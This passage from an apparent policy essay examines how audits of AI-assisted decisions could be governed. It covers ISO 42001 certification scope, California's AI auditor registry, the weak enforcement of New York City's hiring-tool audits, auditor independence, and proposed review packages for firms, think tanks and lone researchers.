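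The certificate may not cover the strategy department. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from AIQI, a group that promotes AI standards, addresses whether an organisation can certify a single department. It says the standard's concept of an organisation is quite flexible. The manufacturer might certify the AI in its customer-service department and display the certificate on its website while the directors used whatever chatbots they liked. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read its scope first.

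### California's registry of AI auditors

Certifiers and other AI auditors will soon face more rules in California. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. SB 813 establishes how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors (full text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

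From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law. California doesn't generally require companies to have their strategic forecasts reviewed, so a review of the manufacturer's closure plan probably wouldn't count, and an unregistered person could carry it out.

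The independence rules would still be a good model for such a review. Registered auditors can't have a relationship with a client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't audit their own work. They must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years and tell the client what they couldn't examine. They also can't stop their employees from reporting misconduct to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit.

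The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. But the audit report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors also don't have to pass an exam to register. At a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to a summary on Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. The final law partly allows for this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

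### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some private AI since July 2023, which makes it the best available test of mandatory audits. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

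The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the city's law doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity.

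In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

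Suppose two employers buy the same software. One bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and 30% on each of two interviews. The other bases 30% on the score and 35% on each interview. Only the first has to commission an audit, and an applicant can't tell which employer she is dealing with. The city had planned to cover most such tools but narrowed the scope late in drafting, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

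*Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for the uncertainty that a missing audit creates. Outsiders can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool is exempt. An employer might also have done an audit and hidden the result. Publishing a poor result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while a single continuing violation of the city's law costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

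The city was also bad at finding violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

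National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the auditors told the department to find out why it had received very few complaints. The low number was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain.

Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and WilmerHale reports that the city plans to add 71 jobs to the department's staff of 450 and has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The added staff should find more of the faults in published audits, but they can't make an employer publish an audit if the law doesn't cover its tool. Connecticut's law on similar tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits.

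Compulsory audits of strategy would probably be harder to enforce than audits of hiring tools. A hiring tool makes many similar decisions, so an auditor can count the results, whereas a manufacturer closes a given plant only once. Almost any board could also say that a chatbot's forecast was only one of several factors. A duty that applied once a plan would cut at least 50 jobs would avoid that argument. The enforcing agency would need to inspect companies without waiting for a complaint.

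### Paid auditors, box-ticking and shared models

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who may go easy on a client they want to keep. Under California's law, reasonable pay isn't a conflict of interest by itself, but someone other than the company could still choose the auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some plants, they assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

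The economists changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a reviewer's opinion of a forecast. Still, the manufacturer could pay for a review and let the workers' representatives choose the reviewer from an agreed list.

Another objection is that audits become box-ticking. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found plenty of evidence for this in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of 116 New York bias audits. Many left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and some used test data instead of records of real applicants. Most reported results above the 0.8 threshold, but including the missing applicants could have changed that. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all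 were women whom the tool rejected, it actually selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, compared with 50% of men. The true ratio is then 0.70.

The city's rules made shallow audits more likely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules leave it unclear how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect and whether they must examine the whole hiring decision or only the software. For strategy, an audit of the software alone would be nearly useless, because it wouldn't show that the chief executive had first asked the chatbot to write the case for closing the plant.

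Auditors can do better than the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on governance and risk to the statistics New York requires. A reviewer of the closure plan could also pick a few claims at random and trace each one to its source, which would be difficult for the company to prepare for. A poor audit is better than none if outsiders can read it, because Gerchick and colleagues could expose gaps only in the audits that employers had published. They also found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so somebody other than the company should keep a copy of each audit.

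A reviewer who uses the planner's model may repeat its mistakes. In a hypothetical plan with ten errors, four come from a misreading that the model repeats whenever it is given the same documents. A reviewer who checks the plan with that model might catch three of the other six errors but none of these four. A person who checks the plan against the original documents and catches half of the ten errors would find five.

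This is a good reason not to rely on AI alone, but it doesn't justify a ban. A model can check every sum and reference in a long plan, while a tired person might check only a few. The reviewer could use AI for these checks and write down her own view of the main assumptions before she reads the model's. A model from another developer would also help, though perhaps not much, since models from six developers made the same errors about call centres in RehearsalBench.

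### What three organisations could do

The packages below are proposals. Nobody has tested them, and their costs are rough estimates.

Suppose the listed manufacturer makes four plans a year that could seriously harm outsiders. If each planning record takes a day and each internal audit takes five, the company will spend 24 staff days a year. Two of the plans would be hard to reverse, so the board committee also hires an outside reviewer for four days on each, which costs $20,000 at $2,500 a day. The committee can postpone a vote, and executives' contracts could let the company withhold a bonus from anyone who hides or alters a record.

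A ten-person think tank can't afford an internal audit department, but it could keep records and get outside reviews in about seven working days a year, or about 0.3% of its staff's time. If it publishes 12 reports a year and spends two hours on each record, the records take three days. The other four days would go to exchanging reviews with another think tank, at one day for each of the four reports with a prominent number, such as the 40,000 jobs. Think tanks that review each other may become too polite, so the reviewers should sign and publish their comments. A funder could hold back the last tenth of a grant until it knows that the record exists.

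A lone researcher could save her prompts, answer one named critic and publish the exchange in half a day per forecast. For four major forecasts a year, that adds up to two days, or about 0.9% of her working year, which is three times the think tank's share. She should therefore do this only for forecasts that other people are likely to rely on.

| | Listed company | Ten-person think tank | Lone researcher |
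|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Internal audit; an outside reviewer if the plan is hard to reverse | Another think tank, for reports with a prominent number | One named critic for each major forecast |
| What outsiders see | A one-page summary | Prompts, calculations and the reviewer's comments | Prompts, calculations and the critic's comments |
| Sanctions | Postponed vote; withheld bonus; legal penalties where they apply | Withheld grant money; public correction | Public correction; loss of readers or grants |
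| Yearly burden | 24 staff days and $20,000 | Seven staff days | Two days |
| Blind spots | Chats on personal phones; options that nobody raised | Private memos; a funder who likes the result | Work for private clients; a critic who is a friend |

The manufacturer's package works only if its directors want to know about problems. If they don't, they can choose a reviewer who won't challenge them or accept a record that leaves out the embarrassing chats. The think tank and the researcher can abandon their packages whenever they like, though readers would notice if the prompts and comments stopped appearing.

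None of these packages would reliably catch the same mistake at all twelve manufacturers. A reviewer who worked for three of them might spot it, but her confidentiality agreements would probably prevent her from telling them about each other's plans. She could still ask each board what would happen to its forecast if its competitors closed their plants too.
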